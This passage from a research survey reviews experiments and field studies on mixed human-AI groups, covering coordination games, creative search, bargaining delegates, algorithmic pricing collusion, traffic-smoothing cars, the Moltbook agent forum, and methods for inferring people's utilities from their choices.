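| Smaller, weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

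Stubborn agents had more influence on the group's ideas but made agreement harder to reach. Imitative agents had less influence on ideas and no clear effect on agreement. The weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had the largest effect. Chen and colleagues think it couldn't keep its descriptions consistent between rounds, which left people free to agree among themselves. Changing the model changed agreement almost as much as the largest difference between any two group compositions, so the shares at which agreement fell and recovered may be different for other models.

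Judging by the participant numbers, each row in both tables represents only one group. The p-value of 0.001 for the 8% rise with three agents therefore reflects differences among players who had influenced each other for 40 rounds. A second all-human group might have differed from the first by just as much. The fall with eight agents is better supported, because the groups with imitative and stubborn agents also had low agreement.

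### Searching for a hidden word

In creative work, early agreement can be a failure. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players looked for a hidden word such as "satellite". Each guess earned a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word, up to about 202 for the word itself. In each of ten rounds, one player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player as a hint. Each kind of group played 200 games. In the mixed games, a person or a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen at random, played each round. The people weren't told that AI agents were taking part.

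The best guess in a round averaged 65 in AI-only games and 88 in games that mixed humans and AI. All-human games fell in between, though they caught up with the mixed games by the last two rounds. A test with only a few rounds would have overstated the lasting benefit of mixing.

Agents scored 0.62 standard deviations higher in mixed games than in AI-only games. People's scores barely differed between mixed and all-human games (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.39). The mixed games' advantage over all-human games must therefore come mostly from the agents, which did better than the people they replaced.

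In AI-only games, the agents stayed close to the hint in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor. Only 37% of the guesses in an AI-only game were distinct words, compared with 58% in a mixed game. People were more willing to abandon a bad hint, and their guesses gave the agents better starting points. Part of the agents' improvement may therefore come from those starting points rather than from better searching, although the agents also tried more varied words in mixed games.

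Li and colleagues then combined two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, without people. The score rose to 73, about a third of the way from the Gemini-only result to the mixed one. Making Gemini's output more random did not help. In their significance tests, they treat all 2,000 rounds per condition as independent, although rounds in the same game share hints. Still, 200 games provide much stronger evidence than a single group.

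People can benefit from agents' discoveries too. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that placed three trained AI agents in the first generation of a chain of learners. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only one in 600 people found alone. The strategy survived through four later generations of only people.

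### Writing and rewriting stories

Two experiments on stories gave conflicting results on whether AI-only groups are more or less diverse than groups of people. The first, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), arranged stories on a five-by-five grid. All positions began with the same story, about a man whose cat is playing with his missing key. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at every position chose a story from the neighbouring positions and elaborated on it. The experiment used one network of people, one of GPT-4o agents and one with both. The paper describes the mixed network as evenly split, but its counts imply that people wrote 254 of the 625 contributions.

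Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, instead passed each story along a chain of six contributors. The first planned the story, the second wrote it, and the other four took it through two rounds of review and revision. In mixed chains, people took one of the four roles (planning, writing, reviewing or revising), and agents running on GPT-4 Turbo did everything else. Each condition had 21 to 24 complete chains.

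Separate groups of people rated the stories for creativity without knowing who had written them. Diversity measures how much the stories in a condition differ from each other. The scales differ between the experiments, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| | AI only | Mixed | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, creativity | 3.57 | 2.33 | 2.48 |
| Networks, diversity over the whole run | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
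| Chains, creativity | 5.10 | 4.54 to 5.33 | 4.35 |
| Chains, diversity | 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.53 |

Raters preferred the AI-only stories to the all-human ones in both experiments. The AI-only stories were more diverse than the all-human ones in the networks, but far less diverse in the chains. The different starting points may explain much of this. People in the network kept John, the cat and the key, which made their stories alike, while GPT-4o dropped them in favour of cosmic themes. In the chains, every story began with its own plan, and people's plans differed more than the AI's. The experiments also measured diversity differently. Shiiku and colleagues compared the words that stories share, while the chain experiment compared their meaning.

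Diversity fell by 0.034 from the first rounds to the last in the AI-only network, as the agents converged on similar themes, but rose by 0.098 in the mixed network, which ended with the highest diversity of the three networks. In AI-only chains, diversity rose slightly with revision (by 0.024), but the agents mostly paraphrased, so the plots stayed much the same. The network trends are less certain than those from the chains because there was only one network per condition.

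Diversity in the mixed chains varied with the role people had. It was 0.36 when a person planned the story, 0.28 when a person wrote the first draft, 0.21 when people reviewed and 0.40 when people revised. The AI agents largely ignored reviewers' advice, and their revisions removed much of what a human writer had added. A human plan survived better, and human revisions came last, so no agent could undo them. Stories that people revised had the lowest creativity rating of the mixed chains, 4.54, but no mixed condition differed significantly from the AI-only one in creativity. To predict a group's output, an evaluator therefore needs to know what the people in it do and who acts after them, as well as how many people there are.

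AI-only groups can also converge when they choose among existing works. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs after seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. These counts shifted the agents' choices about nine times as much as download counts had shifted people's choices in a 2006 experiment. When both groups saw the most popular songs first, the effect on agents was about four times as large. The comparison is rough because the agents read lyrics and the people heard music. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human result.

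### Opinions about red meat

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a similar grid to study whether opinions converge. The grid began with a nearly even mix of statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Over eight rounds, each new participant chose the nearby statement that the group seemed most likely to accept, then reworded it to fit the group's views. A language model coded the results as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for neutral, and the variance of these codes measured polarisation.

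Polarisation ended at 0.45 with people only, 0.36 with Grok agents only and 0.20 with equal numbers of both. This would be another case of a mixed group's result falling outside the range between the two unmixed groups. Statements against the claim had disappeared from the mixed network, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the two sides compromised.

The human-only and mixed networks each ran only once. The AI-only figure is an average of 21 runs, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.49 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single runs. If the human-only and mixed networks vary as much, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.25 between them. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they need repeated runs. Average polarisation in AI-only networks also rose from 0.36 to 0.57 when the researchers asked agents for their own opinion instead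 of the group's.

### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided where the agents went. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let 243 people decide on each turn whether to use AI in a bargaining game. Three players each hold coloured chips and privately value the colours differently. On each turn, one player offers a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, the computer randomly picks one to trade with. Trades can benefit both sides, and the researchers calculated the largest total gain possible in each game.

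Each group of three played three games of nine turns, with a different kind of help available in each game. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. The adviser, coach and delegate all used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players couldn't see whether the others were using the help.

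| Help available to the group | Change in the group's gain, as a share of the maximum | People who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. The changes are relative to groups without AI, which achieved 0.537 of the maximum gain. Those groups came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to have help or not. The improvement with a delegate is significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). People most often preferred the adviser, which hardly helped their group, and many of them wrote that they liked staying in control.

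Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people filtering the AI's suggestions. People changed 29% of the offers the adviser suggested, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 30.5% revised their offer, and people kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time. The AI delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

The accepted trades give only limited support to this explanation:

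| | Trades proposed with AI | Joint gain per trade | Trades proposed by hand | Joint gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser available | 158 | 3.20 | 157 | 2.68 |
| Delegate available | 160 | 3.29 | 186 | 3.11 |

Both kinds of game had about the same number of trades proposed with AI, and those trades were of nearly equal quality. Multiplying the number of trades by the gain per trade shows that almost nine-tenths of the delegate's advantage over the adviser came from trades that people proposed by hand. People's edits may have reduced the adviser's benefit, but they can't directly explain much of the delegate's advantage.

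### Gains for people who didn't use the delegate

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a delegate acts as a market maker, which would explain why it improves offers that it had no part in. A trade needs a willing partner, so a delegate that proposes larger and more valuable swaps also creates gains for the people who accept them. Each trade also changes which chips people hold, and therefore which later trades are possible.

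People who never used the delegate for an offer gained 0.218 of the maximum, about 22% more than the 0.179 gained by players in the groups without AI. People who did use the delegate gained slightly less, at 0.201. In the electricity model, households without an agent similarly benefited from their neighbours' agents.

This benefit is uncertain (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and the non-users had chosen not to delegate, so they may have been better bargainers to begin with. Non-users gained nothing in games with an adviser, even though those games contained almost as many good AI proposals. Zhu and colleagues concluded that self-selection probably explains at least part of the result. Assigning delegates at random would help separate the two explanations.

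In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) replaced some of the human traders in an experimental asset market with algorithms. Algorithms that posted offers and waited for others to accept them raised the total gain, but the increase went to the algorithms, and human traders were no better off.

### Does adding people to a group of agents help?

Adding people helped most clearly in the word search, where the agents were stuck and people's guesses gave them better starting points. In the story networks, adding people to AI agents lowered the creativity ratings but increased diversity by the end. In the bargaining game, groups with a delegate available achieved about 0.62 of the maximum, compared with 0.595 for simulated groups of agents alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

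The description game cannot answer this question. It shows how agents affected agreement among people, but it had no all-agent group to show how people would affect agreement among agents. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing human-only, AI-only and mixed groups while holding the feature under study constant. Even then, the answer may depend on the goal. A person who makes stories more varied improves a collection of stories, but variety would lower everyone's pay in the description game.

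### Believing that a machine is present

In the word search, the opinion network and the bargaining game, people didn't know which contributions came from AI. They might have acted differently if they had known or suspected which ones did.

*Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) isolated the effect of this belief in an asset market. Six traders buy and sell an asset that pays an average dividend of 24 units in each of 15 rounds. It is therefore worth 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. Traders in such markets usually bid the asset far above this value before the price crashes.

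The 216 participants were divided equally among three conditions, with twelve markets in each. In the first, traders knew that everyone in their market was human. In the second, everyone was also human, but traders were told that an algorithm might be present. The third condition included an algorithm, so the announcement was truthful. Bubbles were clearly smaller in the second condition than in the first, although neither contained an algorithm.

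The effect may not hold in every market. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat later found that announcing the possible presence of robots did not change the quality of prices. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, participants could start and stop trading robots while still trading by hand. Bubbles were as large and frequent as in manual markets, and early on there were also sudden crashes and price surges that did not occur in manual markets.

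Beliefs about a partner can also affect creative work and the adoption of shared wording. In a study by Youngblood and colleagues, musicians thought they were improvising with an AI, but a hidden person was responding. They expected less of the music but felt freer to take risks. After the description game, Chen and colleagues showed people nine of their own exchanges and asked whether each partner had been human and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when people thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for how similar the descriptions were. It is unclear whether this belief caused the lower willingness, because people judged their partners partly from the descriptions. Someone who disliked a geometric description may also have taken it as a sign of AI. The preference reversed in the group with eighteen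 agents, but that group had only six people.

Karpus and co-authors found that people expected AI agents to cooperate about as much as other people would, but were less willing to cooperate in return. Yasseri and colleagues describe this as a possible inequality in obligations, in which people rely on a machine's cooperation without feeling they owe it anything. If so, a cooperative agent could do well in self-play and still lose money to people who know it is a machine. Disclosure doesn't always have this effect, since it made no significant difference in Normann and Sternberg's pricing game. The lack of a human victim doesn't fully explain why people exploit machines. In Werner's pricing experiment, another participant received the algorithm's profits, and about three in ten people still repeatedly undercut it.

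## Evidence from real markets, roads and online networks

Firms in real markets seldom announce that they use an AI agent, so a researcher first has to work out which of them do. In return, field data can cover years of decisions with real money at stake, made by firms that chose their own software. Studies that ignore this choice may overestimate the risk of collusion, as Normann, Rulié, Stypa and Werner argue in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*

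### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. Stations must report every price change in real time, but no public record shows which stations use the software.

The researchers inferred adoption from the prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers looked at how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to changes in crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four markers, a statistical test identified the week in which the station's behaviour shifted most sharply. A single shift could have many causes, so a station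 counted as an adopter only if at least two of its four shifts fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because a capable manager might install the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but should affect margins only through adoption. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. If many had, headquarters had probably subsidised it or trained staff to use it, a decision that should have little to do with any one station's manager. The method fails if brands changed their pricing policy when they promoted the software.

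Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if all of them adopted. The size of the increase differs between accounts of the study, which include a draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) and a talk by Ershov, announced in MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024):

| | Average increase in margins after adoption | Increase where all local stations adopted |
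|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, 2021 draft | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov, 2023 | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| MSI, 2024 | – | 30% (two or three stations) |

The draft used three markers instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters, so the percentages may depend on how the researchers inferred adoption. The pattern changed less between versions than the numbers did. In the draft, margins didn't change when only one of two stations adopted, and rose by 3.2 cents per litre when both did.

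The same pattern appeared in Werner's two-firm laboratory markets, where prices rose only once both firms used an algorithm. It fits less well with Brown and MacKay's model, in which one fast algorithm is enough to raise both firms' prices.

Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should help stations without competitors too, and margins at those stations did not rise. The draft has two more pieces of evidence for collusion. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would give it time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This response would make undercutting pointless, but an ordinary price-matching rule would produce the same pattern. Because the software is proprietary, nobody outside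 the companies can check which rule it follows.

Errors in identifying adopters could also hide an effect of partial adoption, because if some markets with one apparent adopter really had none, the average effect in that group would move towards zero. The study also has no market in which a station gave up its software, which is the change that the pricing theorems describe.

### Studies that could identify the software

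*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on which algorithms Swedish petrol stations used, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed their prices much more often once they adopted it, which supports the German method of detecting adoption. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak.

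The Swedish result need not contradict the German one. German margins rose only at stations whose competitors all used AI, and Sweden had so few AI stations that hardly any could have been in that position. The Swedish case also raises a problem with the German study's comparison group. Three of Sweden's four major chains used rule-based algorithms from outside suppliers. If German chains did the same, many stations without the new software were using older programs, and the German study compared the newer programs with a mixture of those and human pricing.

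Another recent study, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), examined large batteries in Australia that store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Their owners set goals such as how much risk to take, and software submits the bids, which can change every five minutes. The study used data on both the software suppliers and every bid. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

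Eschenbaum looked for occasions when a battery held back electricity it could have sold at a profit, then recalculated the market as if the battery had offered that electricity at a lower price. Many such comparisons give an estimate of λ, the weight that the battery's software gives to the profits of rival owners with the same software. A λ of 0 means that the software ignores rivals' profits, and 1 means that it treats them like the owner's. Suppose the lower offer would have earned the battery's owner $100 but, by lowering the market price, cost those rivals $150. An owner who cares only about its own profit should make the lower offer. Software that gives rivals' profits a weight of λ should make it only if 100 − 150λ is positive, so holding back makes sense if λ is above two-thirds.

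In the evening peak, the estimate was close to 1 only where one supplier's software controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity on offer near the market price. There was no sign of the effect below that range, and too few separate owners to test for it above. As a check, Eschenbaum tried 500 matched groups of batteries that used other suppliers in place of the rivals that shared a supplier. None of those groups explained the bids as well.

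The estimated cost to consumers is a modest $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids would have stayed the same. The threshold matters more to an evaluator, who may learn little about the outcome from how many participants delegate without also knowing how many delegate to the same supplier. A test with one copy of each program would miss the effect entirely. The data can't show how people would have bid without the software, because it was already widespread when the data begin.

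*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studies American landlords before and after they adopted pricing software, using adoption records collected by hand for 2005 to 2019. Managers with the software cut rents more in downturns and raised them more in recoveries than managers without it. A statistical test favours a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Under that model, joint pricing adds an average of $25 a month to the rent of each home. One software supplier, RealPage, now has more than 80% of the market, according to Calder-Wang and Kim's slides.

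Landlords whose software pools their data may be maximising joint profit. But the pooled data also gives all of them a better picture of demand, and this alone can change rents even if each landlord acts independently. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. The distinction matters for policy because a ban on coordination would not remove a rent increase caused by better information.

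### A few automated cars among human drivers

Road tests avoid two of these problems because the researchers know which cars are automated and what their software does. The tests concern stop-and-go waves, in which cars on a busy road repeatedly brake and accelerate for no visible reason. A wave grows when each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front.

A simple calculation shows why one automated car might stop a dip in speed from growing. If 20 people drive around a ring and each slows by 10% more than the car ahead, a small dip returns to its starting point 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 times as large, and keeps growing. If an automated car that passes on only a tenth of any dip joins them, the dip returns at 0.67 times its original size and dies out. With 49 human drivers for each automated car, the dip would grow 107-fold between one automated car and the next, so each automated car would have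 to pass on less than 1% of it for the dip to die out.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) ran this experiment with real cars in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. The survey *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a run in which one of the 21 cars (4.8%) was automated. A wave formed and settled into a steady pattern after about 90 seconds. The automated car dissipated the wave, which returned when that car went back to human driving at the end. Since the same people were on the same track throughout, this is strong evidence that the automated car caused the change. However, the track was a ring with no junctions, and the same cars stayed on it throughout.

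In 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, in what was then the largest experiment of its kind on an open motorway. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle, including those outside the study. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed one automated car in one of the four lanes. Around that car, speeds varied less over time and between vehicles.

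The share of automated cars was fixed at 4.8% on the ring, but on the motorway it varies with the traffic and with how far apart the 100 automated cars are, because ordinary cars constantly join and leave. The researchers also couldn't replay the same motorway traffic without the automated cars, as they effectively could on the ring. Smoother speeds don't necessarily mean shorter journeys, and drivers in other lanes can move into any gap that a cautious car leaves.

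Both tests used cars that engineers had designed to calm traffic. The tests show that a small share of automated cars can change how a group of drivers moves, even if the drivers don't deliberately change how they drive. A manufacturer's ordinary cruise control, built for the comfort of one driver, might not have this effect. Neither test included a road with only automated cars, so they can't show whether the benefit would keep growing as more people gave up driving.

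### Moltbook and its hidden people

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and announcing the end of humanity. Many commentators took this as emergent behaviour in a society of machines.

People could influence what appeared on Moltbook in several ways. They wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes, and some bypassed the checks meant to keep humans out. They could also tell an agent to post something immediately. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a 404 Media investigation, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed.

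Li tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. A program activated most agents at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person could interrupt this schedule at any time. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours have the same mean but give 1.21.

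| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by people | 54.8% |

These shares cover the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, out of 55,932 in the data.

The labels can be wrong for agents that run without human involvement. Suppose such an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time. Its coefficient is √(1 − q), so it counts as autonomous only if q is above three-quarters. Interruptions can have a larger effect. An agent that posts every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap among its 20 intervals, scores 1.55, which would suggest heavy human influence. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the study, so including that gap in the calculation could change the labels.

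Regular timing doesn't rule out human control either, because a person can schedule a script. The median account in Li's autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, almost twice the six posts that a four-hour interval would allow, so someone had presumably put many of these accounts on a faster schedule.

Li found no relationship between the timing labels and two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account. The main support for the labels is therefore the shutdown, after which every agent needed new login credentials. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people returned first. This contradicts Li's explanation for a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart, which is that automated agents needed no manual setup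 and returned before people did.

Li traced six of the best-known viral themes to the first account that posted about each. Three of those accounts had irregular timing, one was in the unclear range, and Li couldn't classify the other two by timing. None was clearly autonomous, but this is weak evidence that people were behind the posts. Only 15.3% of all classified accounts were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). The drop in posts with hostility to humanity after the shutdown, from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts, is somewhat better evidence. One would expect such a drop if a few people had been behind those posts and didn't come back, though interest in the theme may also have faded.

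A shared pattern can arise among agents without a human prompt or any interaction between them. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts mentioned "my human". The platform's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, so each agent could have picked up the phrase there without reading another agent's post. An observer could easily take the phrase for slang that had spread from agent to agent, like the conventions that emerge in the naming game.

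Hidden people can also distort statistics about the whole network. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main comment data, and nearly all of those comments appeared on a single day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one human operator, although their comments were more varied than usual, which fits that explanation less well. Either way, an average over all comments would be heavily weighted toward a few scripts and would be a poor measure of how tens of thousands of agents behave together.

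Moltbook was therefore a mix of people and AI agents in unknown proportions, though many people treated it as AI-only. A post that a person dictated is not evidence of emergent behaviour among the agents. Posts that no one dictated are also hard to interpret without something to compare them with. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which studies how accounts on Moltbook describe their identity, names the lack of a comparable human forum as its most important gap. The study also didn't check that the accounts were non-human. An AI-only comparison is missing too, but it would be easier to build than a human one, by running the same agents with the same files on a private server where no person can post.

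## Inferring what people want from their choices

An evaluator who can't recruit people for a test may use human proxies instead. One way to build a proxy is to estimate what a person wants and write a program that pursues it. The estimate is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the person values it. For a seller in Werner's pricing game, the obvious utility function is profit. For a commuter, it could be minus the travel time in minutes, with a few points added for a pleasant route.

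A program could also copy people's recorded actions, as the next section describes, but copying gives little guidance in situations missing from the recordings. A utility function can rank outcomes that nobody has faced yet. It also lets an evaluator calculate whether people gain or lose when AI agents join them.

### Assigned, stated and inferred values

In a laboratory, researchers can assign values by paying people for outcomes, as in the bargaining game with coloured chips. But people may care about more than the payment. For example, the sellers who undercut the algorithm did so at their own expense, apparently to beat their opponent.

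When researchers ask people outside the laboratory what something is worth to them, those people may not know or may have a reason to mislead. For example, an advertiser who tells a search engine that a click is worth $2 might expect the search engine to charge more for future clicks.

The remaining option is to infer people's values from their choices, an approach economists call revealed preference. This always requires an assumption about how what people want leads to what they do. Someone who takes the slow road every day may like the view, or may not know that the other road is faster.

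### Values that leave little regret

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study auctions in which a search engine sells advertising space and advertisers bid an amount per click. The search engine can see their bids, clicks and payments, but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser. The paper assumes only that a bidder ends up with little regret. Collina and colleagues later made the same assumption about people who set prices by hand.

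An advertiser who gets P clicks per auction on average and pays C gains vP − C. Suppose researchers recalculate the auctions with a different constant bid, leaving everyone else's bids unchanged:

| | Clicks per auction | Cost per auction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bid | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Actual bids | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Higher bid | 0.7 | 0.40 |

The higher bid would have brought 0.2 more clicks for an extra 0.20, or 1.0 per extra click. If a click were worth more than that, the advertiser would regret not bidding higher. The lower bid would have saved 0.12 but lost 0.2 clicks, a saving of 0.6 per lost click. If a click were worth less than that, the advertiser would regret not bidding lower. So if the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between 0.6 and 1.0 to them.

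To allow for imperfect bidding, the method accepts regret of up to ε. Every alternative bid must then satisfy

v × (change in clicks) ≤ (change in cost) + ε.

With ε = 0.02, the range widens to between 0.5 and 1.1. Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid had cost only 0.30, a click would have to be worth at most 0.5 and at least 0.6, which is impossible. The smallest ε that allows any value is then 0.01, and the only value it allows is 0.55. Nekipelov and colleagues likewise choose the value with the least regret as their single best estimate, measuring regret as a share of what the best constant bid would have gained.

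They applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers' accounts on the search engine Bing. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of the inferred value. They had almost no regret on nearly 30% of the advertisements, and on the rest regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nobody knew the true values, so the researchers couldn't check the estimates. They had also picked accounts that changed their bids very often, because software probably ran those accounts. Collina and colleagues cite this study in support of their assumption about people, but its data may describe bidding programs better than people.

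### A test with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the method on 120 people. Groups of five bid for five advertising positions, where the chance of a click ranged from 2% to 38%. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes, and its members could change their bids at any time. The researchers randomly assigned the five members values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. They told half the participants their value and let the others work it out from their earnings. They then inferred everyone's value from the second half of the auctions.

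Regret fell as people gained experience. In the second half, people lost 10 to 20% of what the best constant bid would have earned. Those with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The values were assigned at random, so differences between the people can't explain the gap. Someone with a low value does best by accepting a poor position. Nisan and Noti suggest that people found this frustrating and kept bidding too much because they wanted to win.

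The method infers too high a value from this overbidding. Its typical error was 26% under the payment rule that search engines commonly use, in which advertisers pay the lowest bid that would have kept their position. For people with the lowest value, the estimate was on average 37% too high, or about 29 coins instead of 21. If such a person bought a click for 25 coins, an evaluator would record a gain of 4 instead of a loss of 4. A proxy with this inferred value might bid much as the person did and still lead the evaluator to the wrong conclusion about who benefits from AI agents.

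The other half of the groups used a payment rule under which bidding your true value is always best. This gave people a financial incentive to be honest, so bidding was close to stating their values directly. Yet taking a person's average bid as their value gave an error of 23.4%, the same as the regret method.

The value with the least regret isn't necessarily the most likely one. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, instead average all possible values, giving each a weight of e^(−λ × regret). The larger λ is, the faster the weight falls as regret rises. In one example, they hid a payoff in a two-player game and tried to recover it from 200 rounds of play:

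| Possible payoff | Player's regret | Weight with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 0.01 |

Regret is lowest at 13, but it rises slowly below 13 and steeply above it, so a payoff of 10 is much more plausible than one of 16. The weighted average over all whole numbers from 0 to 100 is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

The averaging method also had the smallest errors overall. The table gives the root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily. The last row is a benchmark that assigns everyone the average value of 33 coins.

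| Method | Two-player games | Auctions that reward true bids (coins) | Auctions with the common rule (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume equilibrium | 3.41 | 6.46 | 9.73 or 9.87 |
| Least regret | 3.25 | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Average weighted by regret | 2.29 | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Guess 33 for everyone | – | 8.49 | 8.49 |

Under the common payment rule, both methods that assume equilibrium did worse than the guess. Choosing the value with the least regret did barely better than the guess, and the weighted average did clearly better. Part of the weighted average's advantage may come from pulling extreme estimates towards the middle of the range, where most of the assigned values were.

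### Choices with random mistakes

Noisy-choice models assume that people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The standard version, known as the logit or quantal response model, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[U(A) − U(B)])).

U is the expected utility of an option, and η measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose a seller expects a utility of 3 from a high price and 2 from a low price. With η = 1, the seller picks the high price 73% of the time. With η = 3 this rises to 95%, and with η = 0 it falls to 50%.

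To infer utilities, a researcher works backwards from how often a person picks each option. If someone picks A 73% of the time, then η times the difference in utility is 1. The difference could be 1 with η = 1, or 2 with η = 0.5. The researcher can't tell from these choices alone whether the person cares little about the outcome or makes many mistakes.

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested such models on 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with known money payoffs. Each of the 4,900 participants played 20 different games and received no feedback between them. The researchers scored each model on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model with noisy choice, risk aversion and one step of reasoning about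 the opponent scored 82%.

The score rose to 96% when the model allowed two steps of reasoning and let the noise vary between games. People chose less reliably in complicated games and took longer to decide. A proxy with η fitted to a simple game would therefore make too few mistakes in a complicated market. The study covers only people's first attempt at each game, so it can't show how the noise changes with practice.

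### Sequences of actions

Some choices make sense only in light of what happens later. In Werner's two-firm game, undercutting the algorithm earns a person 180 instead of 120, but only 30 in the next round. Let δ be the weight the person gives to the next round's profit. Staying at 4 is better if

120 + 120δ > 180 + 30δ, which simplifies to δ > 2/3.

So if the person cares only about profit and understands the algorithm, the choice reveals a fair amount of patience.

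Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of reasoning to long sequences of actions. It takes recorded actions and searches for rewards that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward for each step and searches for actions that maximise the total. A program can try one set of rewards, work out how someone who wanted them would act in each situation, compare this with the recordings, and adjust the rewards.

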